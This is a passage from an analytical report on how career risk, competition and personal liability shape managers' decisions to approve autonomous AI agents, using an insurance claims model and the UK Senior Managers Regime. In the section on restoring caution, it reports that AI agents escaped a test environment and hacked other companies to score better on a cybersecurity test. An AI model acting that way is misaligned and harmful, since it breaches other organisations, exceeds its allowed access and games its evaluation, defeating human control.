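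The same arrangement would be worthwhile if the handler could stop failures. To do that, the handler needs time to read the doubtful claims, enough information to recognise a fault and the authority to switch the agent off. Without these, the handler mainly protects the manager from blame.

Requiring more managers to sign off weakens the brake when they divide the risk of blame for a failure but each get full credit for a success. Three managers can all list the same successful project in their annual reviews, for example. Suppose all three must approve the agent, and the company will dismiss only one of them after a failure. Each then has a q of about 0.27. If each still receives the full $20,000 for a deployment, each one's threshold rises to 12.5%, above the company's own 10%. If they split the $20,000, the threshold stays at 4.2%.

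Wiles advises giving every agent a human owner who will answer for its mistakes. British financial regulation already requires firms to name senior managers for certain responsibilities. Some newer laws bar a company from blaming the AI in court, though they do not settle which employee the company blames internally. But if the insurer launches the agent first and then names a handler as its owner, the manager has even less to fear.

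## What competition does to the brake

In the example so far, the claims manager loses only a small bonus by refusing an AI system, which is realistic while other insurers are also holding back. Once rivals let agents settle claims in minutes, a manager who keeps a handler on every file has to explain slower service and a bigger wage bill. Competition therefore makes refusing riskier for the manager. It also makes a failure less damaging to the manager if rivals fail in the same way, and it leaves the people who review AI systems with less time and less power to stop them.

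### The price of refusing

The penalty for holding back is the career cost to an approver of refusing or delaying an AI deployment. In the worked model, let r be the chance that the manager loses the job for refusing. Dismissal still costs the manager D, or $600,000, so refusing now costs rD on average. Approving brings the manager bV, or $20,000, and costs pqD on average, where p is the chance that the agent fails and q is the chance of dismissal after a failure. The manager approves if bV − pqD is greater than −rD, so the failure threshold becomes:

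(bV + rD) / (qD)

If r is 2%, the threshold is 32,000/480,000, or 6.7%. The table also shows what happens if q halves, as it does when a company spreads the blame for a failure among several people.

| Chance of losing the job for refusing (r) | Threshold if q = 0.8 | Threshold if q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The insurer's threshold is 10% and society's is 3.3%, so a one in twenty chance of being dismissed for refusing is enough to make the manager less cautious than the company.

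When r is 2%, the manager expects to lose $8,800 by approving the agent with a 6% chance of failure and $12,000 by refusing it. The manager therefore approves it, and society loses $1.6 million on average. Both choices now threaten the manager's job, so the manager has more to fear than before but is less cautious about the agent.

The penalty also moves the manager from wanting too much testing to wanting too little. Delaying an agent by a year benefits society only if it cuts the chance of failure by at least 1.7 percentage points. Without the penalty, the manager would have accepted the delay for a cut of only 0.9 points. If the delay carries a 2% chance of dismissal, the manager will accept it only for a cut of at least 3.3 points.

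Some penalty for refusing can be useful. When policyholders gained $3 million from quick payment, society's threshold was 8.3% and the manager's was 4.2%, which was too cautious. An r of 3.3% would raise the manager's threshold to match society's. But a company that penalises every refusal equally discourages its managers from refusing a 12% agent just as much as a 2% one. It would do better to review the pilot results first and penalise only the refusals that those results don't justify.

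### Targets for using AI

Nobody has measured r for people who refuse to let an AI system act alone. The nearest evidence is about people who use too little AI in their own work, which many employers now penalise. The consultancy Accenture promotes only staff who use its AI tools and has dismissed people who refused to adapt, according to *If you want to get promoted, you've got to do the things* (Rogelberg, 2026). Meta told employees that their reviews would cover their "AI-driven impact" from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). The accounting firm KPMG already tracks how staff use AI and is assessing them on it this year, according to Bloomberg's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews*.

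Rewarding employees for AI proficiency seems to be common. HiBob, which sells personnel software, polled 1,200 people who make decisions about AI at their organisations. Of these, 67% said their organisation linked AI proficiency to promotion, and 50% said it linked proficiency to performance ratings (Tilo, 2026, *AI skills now linked to promotion and performance at work*).

Some companies in China rank employees by their consumption of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes and a vendor charges for. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) attributes much of this to managers' fear of missing out on AI. It describes staff who had to pass off plans they had written themselves as AI's work to get them approved.

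A claims manager could meet most of these targets without giving up sign-off, because an agent at level 3 uses about as many tokens as one at level 4. But to meet a target for the share of claims settled without a handler, the manager would have to let the agent decide alone. Usage targets may still affect sign-off indirectly, because a manager whose performance review depends on enthusiasm for AI may not want a reputation for blocking it.

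Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 American workers in February 2026, including 660 who were unemployed after a layoff. Tech workers who used AI less than once a month had an 18% predicted probability of being in the laid-off group, compared with 6% for those who used it at least monthly, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026).

This gap does not prove that people lose their jobs because they avoid AI. Employers may have given the best AI tools to the teams they meant to keep, and people in declining roles may have had less use for them. Gallup adjusted its broader comparison of laid-off and employed workers for age, education and industry, but James and Pendell acknowledge in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that skills, type of role or unmeasured factors could explain the difference.

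The survey also counted only people who were still out of work. If AI users found new jobs faster, they would be underrepresented in the laid-off group even if employers had dismissed users and non-users at the same rate. Only about 13% of the 660 laid-off workers came from the technology industry, which would be roughly 86 people.

Even if the effect were causal, it would apply to using AI, which is a different decision from letting it settle claims alone. Someone can use AI every day and still refuse to do the latter, so the 12-point gap should not be used as r in the model, where it would raise the threshold to 19.2%. The figures could still weaken the brake by changing what managers believe. A claims manager who has read that avoiding AI triples the risk of a layoff may think refusal endangers their job, whether or not it does.

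### Failing along with everyone else

In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves, because employers judge a mistake less harshly if other managers made it too.

Suppose a manager at each of two insurers is deciding whether to deploy the same kind of AI claims agent. Each has run a pilot that went well or badly. The result is informative only if the manager is talented, and neither manager knows whether he or she is. One manager, the leader, decides first, and the other, the follower, sees that decision. Employers see both decisions, find out whether the agents work, and then revise their opinions of the managers.

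The model's main assumption is that talented managers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Reputational Herding*, a lecture on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) wrote, "Smart agents observe a piece of the same truth". If an unforeseeable problem, such as a new kind of storm claim, is going to make the AI agents fail, every talented manager's pilot will miss it.

In an invented example, half of all managers are talented, and the agents are as likely to work as to fail. A talented manager's pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time and an untalented manager's 50%. Two talented managers always get the same result. Employers who assume that each manager acted on his or her own pilot will reach these estimates.

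| What the follower did | What happened | Chance that the follower is talented |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, like the leader | The agents worked | 65% |
| Approved, like the leader | The agents failed | 46% |
| Refused, unlike the leader | The agents failed | 53% |
| Refused, unlike the leader | The agents worked | 13% |

If the follower and the leader are both wrong, the estimated chance that the follower is talented falls only from 50% to 46%, because both may be talented people who saw the same misleading evidence. If only the follower is wrong, it falls to 13%, because the two managers cannot both be talented if their pilots disagreed, and the leader was the one who got it right.

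Now suppose the leader approved and the follower's pilot went badly. The two pilots' results cancel out, so the follower thinks the agents are as likely to work as to fail. The follower approves, because approving would give an average reputation of about 56% and refusing would give 33%.

Employers eventually realise that followers approve agents regardless of their pilot results. They then learn nothing from a follower's approval, and their estimate of the follower's talent stays at 50% whether the agent works or fails. The leader's decision did depend on a pilot, so their estimate of the leader's talent falls to 29% after a failure. Every later manager is in the same position as the follower, so the first manager to approve a failed agent may suffer for it, while later managers can say that everyone else was doing the same.

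Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not require talented managers to make the same mistakes, except in special cases such as the even odds in the example above. If people already expect the agents to work, a good pilot and a bad one cancel out and leave that expectation in place. The follower then approves because the leader is probably right. They also found that herding is certain to start in a long enough line of managers.

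Copying can be sensible, however. A manager who sees five other insurers approve an agent after good pilots has some evidence that it works, and might follow them even with no reputation to protect. An outsider would find it hard to tell this manager from one who copies the others to avoid blame.

Herding can also keep the brake on. If the leader refuses, followers refuse too, even after good pilots. Most insurers have not yet let agents act alone, so a claims manager who approves one today is closer to the leader's position and has good reason to worry. The restraint may therefore last for years and then end quickly once a few respected insurers let agents act alone.

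In the worked model, q falls when many rivals have the same problem. If q halves to 0.4 while r is 5%, the manager's threshold reaches 20.8%, which is twice the insurer's and six times society's.

When many firms make the same choice, the harm can also be larger. If ten insurers rely on the same vendor's model, one bad update could cause ten $60 million failures at once, and each manager could defend the choice by pointing to the other nine. This gives managers a reason to choose the vendor everyone else uses. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) reports that 76% of the 900 chief executives in a Harris Poll survey said they already depended too heavily on too few AI vendors. Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells software for building and monitoring AI systems.

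### Less time and less power to say no

A manager with only an afternoon to examine each agent may be unable to tell those with a 2% chance of failure from those with an 8% chance. Such a manager refused them all when the market was split evenly between the two and there was little to lose by refusing. With r at 2%, the threshold is 6.7%, and the manager approves them all, at an average loss to society of $1 million per agent. With enough time to tell them apart, the manager would approve the 2% agents and block the 8% ones, which is best for society. Hurried reviews are therefore more dangerous when managers have more to lose by refusing.

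Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

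If Amazon did ask for the extra checks, someone had to find time to do them. PC Gamer complained in *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* that the company wanted more oversight from fewer people. AI tools let junior engineers produce more code, so each senior engineer would have more to read, and the easiest way to keep up would be to read it less carefully.

Approvers also lose power when decisions about AI move up the company. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed 640 chief executives for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), and 72% said they were the main decision-maker on AI, twice the share of the year before. A claims manager who refuses a project that the chief executive has chosen is turning down the chief executive as well as the technology department.

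People lower down in a company may see problems that top executives do not. In another Harris poll for Dataiku, 73% of senior data executives thought that top executives underestimated how hard it is to make AI reliable (Virtualization Review, 2025). Only 19% always required agents to show how they reached their answers before approving them (Dataiku, 2025).

Yet 52% of those data executives had delayed or blocked an agent because they could not explain its decisions. In Dataiku (2026), 85% of chief information officers, who run companies' technology, said that gaps in tracing or explaining AI's decisions had delayed or stopped projects. Dataiku sells software to close such gaps, so it has an interest in finding them. Still, the answers suggest that reviewers could often say no, at least until early this year.

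### Chief executives who fear both mistakes

Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right. The survey does not show whether they feared deploying a dangerous system or falling behind. Few chief executives said they were investing in AI because they felt pressured to act or risk falling behind, with shares of 26% in Britain, 23% in the United States and 3% in India. Most of those outside Britain were confident that AI would pay off. These answers don't suggest that fear of rivals drives most investment, although executives may be reluctant to tell BCG, which advises companies on AI, that they are following the crowd.

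In Dataiku's survey of chief executives, 80% said their job would be at risk by the end of 2026 if AI failed to deliver, up from 74% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who were confident about deploying agents at scale fell from 41% to 31%, but 83% still planned to put agents into full production in 2026. At least half were therefore planning to deploy agents without being confident about it.

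The comparison between years is shaky because the 2025 survey covered 500 chief executives in Europe and the United States (Mollman, 2025, *The vast majority of CEOs are fearful of losing their jobs*), while the 2026 survey added the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In the United States alone, the share who feared for their jobs barely changed, from 79% to 81%. The fall in confidence is harder to attribute to the added countries, since BCG found chief executives in Japan and the Middle East more confident about AI than those in Europe and the United States.

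Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, said in 2025 that other chief executives feared being accused of recklessness if they moved too fast and being replaced by a keener rival if they moved too slowly. The 2026 answers fit that description, with 79% worried about legal exposure from agents and 65% worried more about investing too much in AI than too little. However, the worry about overinvesting was largely about being stuck with the wrong vendor.

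Under competition, career risk therefore gives people a reason to deploy as well as a reason to hold back. A survey that asks only whether people fear for their jobs cannot show whether that fear slows deployment or speeds it up. The worked model requires separate values for q and r, and nobody has published good estimates of either for people who approve AI systems.

Tying pay to AI results can also raise the threshold. In Dataiku's survey of chief information officers, 85% expected their pay to depend on measurable results from AI. If such pay doubled the claims manager's share of the gain to 2%, the threshold would rise to 8.3%. An r of 2% alone would raise it to 6.7%. Only the two together would raise it past the insurer's own limit, to 10.8%.

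Someone who fears both mistakes will probably look for a decision that looks like progress and is hard to blame them for. At the insurer, that might mean announcing an agent for every type of claim but still requiring a handler to approve most of them. About half of the chief executives in Dataiku's survey still required human approval for business-critical decisions. This compromise could protect policyholders, unless the insurer gives handlers so many files that they can't review them properly.

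### The companies that build the models

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are the hardest case for the informal brake. Their systems could cause much greater harm than a claims agent, and the person who approves deployment is often an executive whose wealth depends on the company's success.

Many of these companies pay staff partly in shares that employees forfeit if they leave too early. The threshold can be written as bV/(qD) + r/q, where D is what dismissal would cost the approver. Suppose D is $6 million in lost shares and salary instead of $600,000, with the other figures unchanged. If nobody penalises refusals (r = 0), the threshold falls from 4.2% to 0.4%, which makes the approver very careful. If r is 5%, the threshold is 6.7%, because the approver can now lose the $6 million by refusing as well. However valuable the job, the threshold cannot fall below r/q, which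 here is 6.25%.

Owning shares can also increase the approver's reward for a release. If a release would add $200,000 to the value of those shares, the thresholds return to 4.2% without the penalty and 10.4% with it. The risk that a failure would lower the share price would make the approver more careful again, but only to the extent that the company itself would bear the harm.

Competition also changes what the company wants. Suppose the model's figures apply to two rival companies, each considering a system with a 12% chance of failure. If only one deploys, it takes $3 million of business from the other. The table shows the average result for one of them.

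| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −$3 million |
| Company deploys | +$2.6 million | −$0.4 million |

Each company does $2.6 million better by deploying, whatever its rival does, so both deploy and lose $0.4 million each. Both would have been better off holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders lose another $4.8 million on average for each system. Each company's failure threshold has risen from 10% to 25%, because the company now counts the business it would gain or keep by deploying. Society's threshold has not changed, because any business one company gains comes from the other.

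This also explains why a company might punish an approver for refusing. The refusal costs the company money, even though both companies would gain if they agreed to refuse together.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies described their own position in similar terms. In their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

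*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a chief executive thinks one company cannot safely slow down alone, a manager who reports to that chief executive can hardly expect to slow it down by refusing to sign off on a deployment. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI that competitive pressure favours whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk".

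The letter is weaker evidence about careers, because it discusses pressure on companies and countries and does not mention anyone's job or shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their employees took little risk by signing. Only roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed, by a count that thezvi cites. Companies may also like an argument that makes slowing down the government's job. But the letter shows that many people close to these decisions do not trust private caution to last under competition.

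### What might restore caution

A bad enough failure can make a company stop, even in a race. On 21 July 2026, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan reported that OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

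This is good evidence that competition does not remove all restraint. But the pause came after the breach, and the chief executive had the authority to order it. An approver who had asked for the same pause a month earlier could not have cited a breach. Incidents are also likely to have less effect as they become familiar, if employers excuse common failures, as the herding model predicts.

Customers may also punish careless companies, though only for failures they can see. In Dataiku's survey, 57% of chief executives said that being unable to explain an AI system's decisions could cause a crisis of trust or damage the brand. If the insurer expected a failure to cost it $40 million instead of $20 million because policyholders would leave, its own threshold would fall from 10% to 5%, and it would have less reason to punish a manager for refusing the 6% agent. Liability insurers could have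 a similar effect by refusing to cover losses from AI.

Some chief executives also delay AI projects because the law is uncertain. In Dataiku's survey, 51% had done so, up from 37% the year before. This company-level caution could protect a manager who wants to wait, since "the rules aren't clear yet" is an easier reason to give than a personal doubt.

Some of the pressure to use AI may ease because AI costs money. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that by July 2026 companies were rethinking their incentives for staff to use it as the bills came in. Token targets have also had poor results. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) reports that Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University has found that mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later feel devalued and start using AI just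 to comply.

Lower token targets would probably do little for the claims manager. An agent that replaces handlers saves money, so a company worried about costs may want it more. To restore the manager's caution, the insurer would have to reduce r itself. It could record each refusal with the manager's reasons and the pilot results, then check a year later how similar agents had performed at other insurers. A manager who had refused an agent that went on to fail elsewhere would then get some credit.

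## Can the law formalise the brake by naming a person?

An insurer can give its managers credit for refusals that prove right, but it can also stop doing so when a rival pulls ahead. Some people therefore want the law to set the penalty. A statute or a regulator would name the person responsible for a system and punish them if their carelessness causes a failure. Supporters expect personal liability to survive competition because an employer cannot simply waive it.

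In the worked model, naming one person in advance makes it harder to spread the blame. If the claims manager would otherwise have had only a 0.4 chance of losing the job after a failure, being named might raise that chance back to 0.8. That alone would lower the failure threshold from 8.3% to 4.2%, even without a fine. A fine or a ban would make a failure still worse for the manager. The manager would also have a better answer for an impatient chief executive, since "I could be banned from the industry for this" is harder to dismiss than a private doubt.

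### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Britain has applied this idea to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018, through the Senior Managers Regime. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers avoided punishment by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run the regime. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the PRA oversees the soundness of banks and insurers.

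The regime lists senior management functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of operations. Nobody may take one of these posts without a regulator's approval. With each application, the firm submits a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will answer for. Most larger firms also keep a map of how the statements fit together, so that a supervisor can spot any activity that nobody is responsible for.

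When several people share a function, the regulators expect each of them to be accountable for all of it. This could fix a weakness in the model. Three managers who each took full credit for a deployment but only a third of the blame had a threshold of 12.5%. If each expected all of the blame, the threshold would fall back to 4.2%.

If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator establishes who was responsible for that part of the business at the time and asks whether that person took the steps someone in the post could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. The regulator has to prove that the steps fell short. Parliament first planned to make managers prove their innocence, but dropped the plan in 2016.

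A manager who fails the "reasonable steps" test faces public censure, a fine with no upper limit, suspension or a ban from the industry. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail, but it does not cover insurers.

The case closest to the claims agent involved the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised the sister company properly, and had relied too readily on that company's assurance that it was ready. A claims manager who accepts a vendor's word that an update is safe would make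 a similar mistake.

That claims manager, however, would probably not be the named person, because insurers usually place such a post below the senior management functions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regulators see no need for a dedicated senior manager for AI, and expects them to look mainly to the chief operations function. The operations chief would therefore carry the legal risk, even though the claims manager signed the form.

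This might still help, because an operations chief who could be fined has reason to ask about the pilot's results and to back a manager who refuses. But the chief also has reason to collect the manager's signature as evidence of sensible delegation, which would shift the blame back to the manager.

### Where AI strains the regime

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach to AI in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the guidance was to cover how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported similar concern among lawyers, with calls to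 close gaps that could leave managers answering for AI failures under rules written before anyone had such systems in mind.

The FCA had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to study the longer-term effects of AI on retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) adapts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues to show how people's work changes as AI takes on more of it. The insurance examples below were added for this report.

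| Human role | Division of work | At the insurer | Does the regime cope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person uses AI as a tool | A handler asks for a summary of a policy | Yes |
| Collaborator | The person and AI plan and act together | A handler and the agent work through a claim | Yes |
| Consultant | AI recommends; the person guides and decides | The agent suggests refusing; the handler decides | Yes |
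| Approver | AI prepares actions; the person authorises them | The handler releases a payment the agent has prepared | Under strain without guidance |
| Observer | AI acts within set limits; the person monitors | The agent pays or refuses; the handler watches | Under strain without guidance |

The "approver" on this scale is again the handler who clears individual payments, and the insurer's proposal would make that handler an observer. So in Mills's account, the difficulty begins one step before sign-off becomes optional. That makes sense if a handler's signature no longer shows that anyone understood the decision.

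Mills says the strain arises because AI's decisions may be too opaque for a manager to follow and because a model's performance may drift after the firm has tested it. A regulator might then be unable to tell who was responsible in practice, or the person named on paper might have had no meaningful control. Suppose the operations chief at the insurer approved a thorough pilot, and six months later a vendor update made the agent misread the dates on photographs. Nobody could fairly blame the chief for failing to foresee that fault, but it might be fair to blame him or her for not having every update tested before it went live. That depends on what "reasonable steps" means for a system that changes.

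No firm contributing to the Review wanted to replace the accountability model. Respondents wanted the regulator to spell out the reasonable steps, which they thought would give managers "greater confidence in adopting delegated and autonomous AI". Clearer rules would therefore make the brake fairer but also weaker. That need not harm the public, provided managers gain confidence by testing updates and not just by learning which documents to keep.

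The Review also considers competitive arms races, in which a firm bent on growth may treat fines as a cost of doing business. Mills thinks personal accountability could counter this, because the person who answers for a breach cannot dismiss it as a business expense as easily.

The FCA published the promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October as a collection of good practices and areas for improvement. Governance and accountability is one of its three subjects, according to the Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), and the FCA still does not plan any rules specific to AI. A month later the FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

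Managers therefore know they will answer for their agents, but may not know what counts as enough care. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the October publication "shines little light on regulatory expectations", according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Managers may soon learn from cases instead. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to tighten after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 companies. Managers would probably learn more from a few well-explained decisions about real systems than from a longer list of good practices, though those held responsible in these cases might reasonably object that this is unfair to them.

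### The responsible officer in American law

American law has a harsher way of holding individuals responsible, but it applies to fewer of them. In 1971 government inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to the company's president, John Park. He consulted his staff, who told him that the manager in Baltimore was dealing with it, but a second inspection in 1972 again found contaminated food. A jury convicted Park personally, and the judge fined him $250.

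The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he had intended the violation or taken part in it. Under this rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an officer can avoid conviction by showing that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation.

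The penalties can be heavier than Park's. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran Quality Egg, to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld the sentences the next year.

The Park doctrine fits AI failures well in one respect, because a senior officer often knows too little about a system to have intended any harm, and may have avoided learning more. Under Park, ignorance is not a defence if the officer had the power to act. Five days before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, a manager warned executives about the cars' safety, but prosecutors charged only the safety driver. If Arizona had made it an offence for a company to test unsafe vehicles, and its courts had followed Park, prosecutors could have asked which of those executives had the authority to stop the tests.

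But the doctrine requires an underlying offence. Courts have applied it mainly under statutes that protect public health and welfare, such as those on food, drugs and pollution. The United States has no general crime of deploying a badly tested AI system, so Park would not apply to an operations chief whose agent had wrongly refused claims through an honest error.

That gap helps explain why some legal commentators argued in 2026 that AI companies should face criminal liability partly because it would make it possible to prosecute their officers. A company cannot go to prison, and a rich one may pay a fine without changing much. But once the company has committed an offence, prosecutors can ask who had the power to prevent it.

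The offence is hard to define. A law that punished any deployment that later went wrong would punish bad luck, and officers could be sure of avoiding punishment only by deploying nothing. An offence of leaving a system running after a specific warning of serious danger, or of concealing test results from a regulator, would be easier to justify. It would cover the worst conduct, but not the ordinary misjudgement in the worked model, where a manager honestly accepts a 6% chance of failure.

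### Does personal exposure change conduct?

Some of the best evidence comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under common law, much of a bride's property passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it if his bank collapsed. States then passed laws that let newly married women keep their property separate. A banker who married after the change had less of his household's wealth at stake than one who married before it, even if they worked in the same state at the same time.

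Banks whose managers had married under the new laws took more risk. They borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep extending loans to borrowers who could not repay. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest where the wife was relatively rich, as one would expect if protecting her money caused the extra risk-taking. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of a difference that would matter mainly for men with rich wives.

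Koudijs and colleagues also found no evidence that counties gained more capital investment when bankers had less to lose. The caution that came with personal exposure therefore does not seem to have deprived the local economy of capital. This should encourage supporters of personal liability, because depositors were outsiders who bore part of the loss, much as policyholders would at the insurer.

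Doctors provide a less encouraging example. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examines the American military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals could not sue over negligent care. Their family members treated at the same hospitals could sue, as could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. When the military closed base hospitals, many patients had to move to civilian ones, where active-duty patients gained the right to sue. The paper compares how treatment changed for active-duty patients and for family members, which separates the effect of liability from the effect of the hospital.

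Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This implies that the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to order extra care with no visible benefit. The researchers called their evidence suggestive. It is also not a pure test of personal liability, because families who sued over care in a military hospital sued the government, not the doctor. The doctors themselves faced something closer to career risk, since a successful claim could damage their professional record.

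The two studies differ in who paid for the caution. A banker who turned down a risky loan gave up some of his own profit, and his loss grew with the bank's. When a doctor ordered another scan, someone else paid for it. The claims manager is more like the doctor, since the insurer pays for a longer pilot and the manager loses only 1% of the gain. Personal liability will therefore probably lead to extra testing, which benefits the public only if it finds faults.

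There is less evidence about the Senior Managers Regime itself. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. But firms may hesitate to tell their own regulator that its rules do not work, and the survey had no comparison group. Managers who keep better records may also feel they are behaving better while approving the same things as before. Nobody has yet shown that the regime makes firms give AI less autonomy or choose safer systems.

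Few managers have been penalised, either. The best-known fine is the £642,430 that Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. The small number of penalties could mean that the rules deter misconduct, as supporters can argue, or that the regulator finds cases too hard to prove.

### How large should the sanction be?

Suppose a claims manager who loses the job over a failure also receives a fine and a ban, which together cost the manager another $600,000. The personal cost D doubles to $1.2 million. With q at 0.8, a failure now costs the manager $960,000 on average, and the threshold falls to 20,000/960,000, or 2.1%. This is below society's threshold of 3.3%, so the manager, who was slightly too bold before, is now clearly too cautious.

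| Chance of failure | Expected result for society | Decision without the sanction | Decision with the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$0.8 million | Approves | Approves |
| 3% | +$0.2 million | Approves | Blocks |
| 3.8% | −$0.28 million | Approves | Blocks |
| 6% | −$1.6 million | Blocks | Blocks |

The sanction stops the 3.8% agent, as its supporters want, but it also stops the 3% agent, which would have done more good than harm. If proposals were spread evenly across these levels of risk, society would lose more than twice as much from the good ones blocked as it would save from the bad ones stopped. The manager would also spend up to $960,000 of the company's money to remove one percentage point of risk, a reduction worth only $600,000 to society.

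A sanction of $150,000 would have made the manager's threshold equal to society's. The fine on Abarca was worth about $100,000 at the time, and a fine of that size would lower the manager's threshold to 3.6% if it were certain to follow a dismissal. So modest fines could be enough in the model, as long as managers expect to pay them. If only one dismissal in ten led to the $600,000 sanction, the threshold would fall only from 4.2% to 3.8%.

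Those figures assume that the manager loses only the bonus by refusing, but competition can also put the manager's job at risk. With a 2% chance of losing the job for refusing, the manager's threshold was 6.7%. The $600,000 sanction would cut it to 32,000/960,000, or 3.3%, the same as society's. A sanction that would otherwise be too harsh can therefore be about right under competition.

A fine makes approving an agent riskier relative to refusing it, because the manager pays only after a failure, whereas the manager could lose a more valuable job either way. However, if refusing carries a 5% chance of dismissal, even the doubled penalty leaves the threshold at 5.2%, and the manager approves agents that harm the public.

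The "reasonable steps" test can reduce excessive caution. If a manager knows exactly what care the regulator expects and takes it, a failure still threatens the manager's job but brings no fine. The threshold returns to 4.2%, and the 3% agent goes ahead. If the manager thinks there is an even chance that the regulator will later judge the steps inadequate, the threshold is 2.8% and the agent stays blocked. The unclear expectations that Rundle complains about therefore harm policyholders as well as managers. A strict rule on the Park model offers less protection, because an officer who took sensible care may still have had the power to do more.

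No single penalty amount suits every failure. If the agent could cause a total loss of $600 million, a manager facing the $1.2 million penalty would still accept a risk six times as high as society would. To make the manager as cautious as society, the penalty would have to be $7.5 million, which is more than most managers own. Prison can deter people beyond what they could pay, and this is the strongest reason to keep criminal penalties for conduct that risks a catastrophe. If the same threat applied to an ordinary claims agent, it would mostly stop managers from deploying useful systems.

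### Who pays the fine

A sanction deters a manager only if the manager expects to bear it. American companies commonly promise to indemnify their officers, which means paying their legal costs and often their settlements or fines. Delaware law, under which many large companies are incorporated, broadly allows this for officers who acted in good faith. Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when the company cannot or will not.

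In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found 13 cases from a 25-year period in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning board members with no management job there, had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. Executives are more exposed because they run the business and plaintiffs can more easily show what they knew. Still, someone else often ends up paying a large legal claim against a named person.

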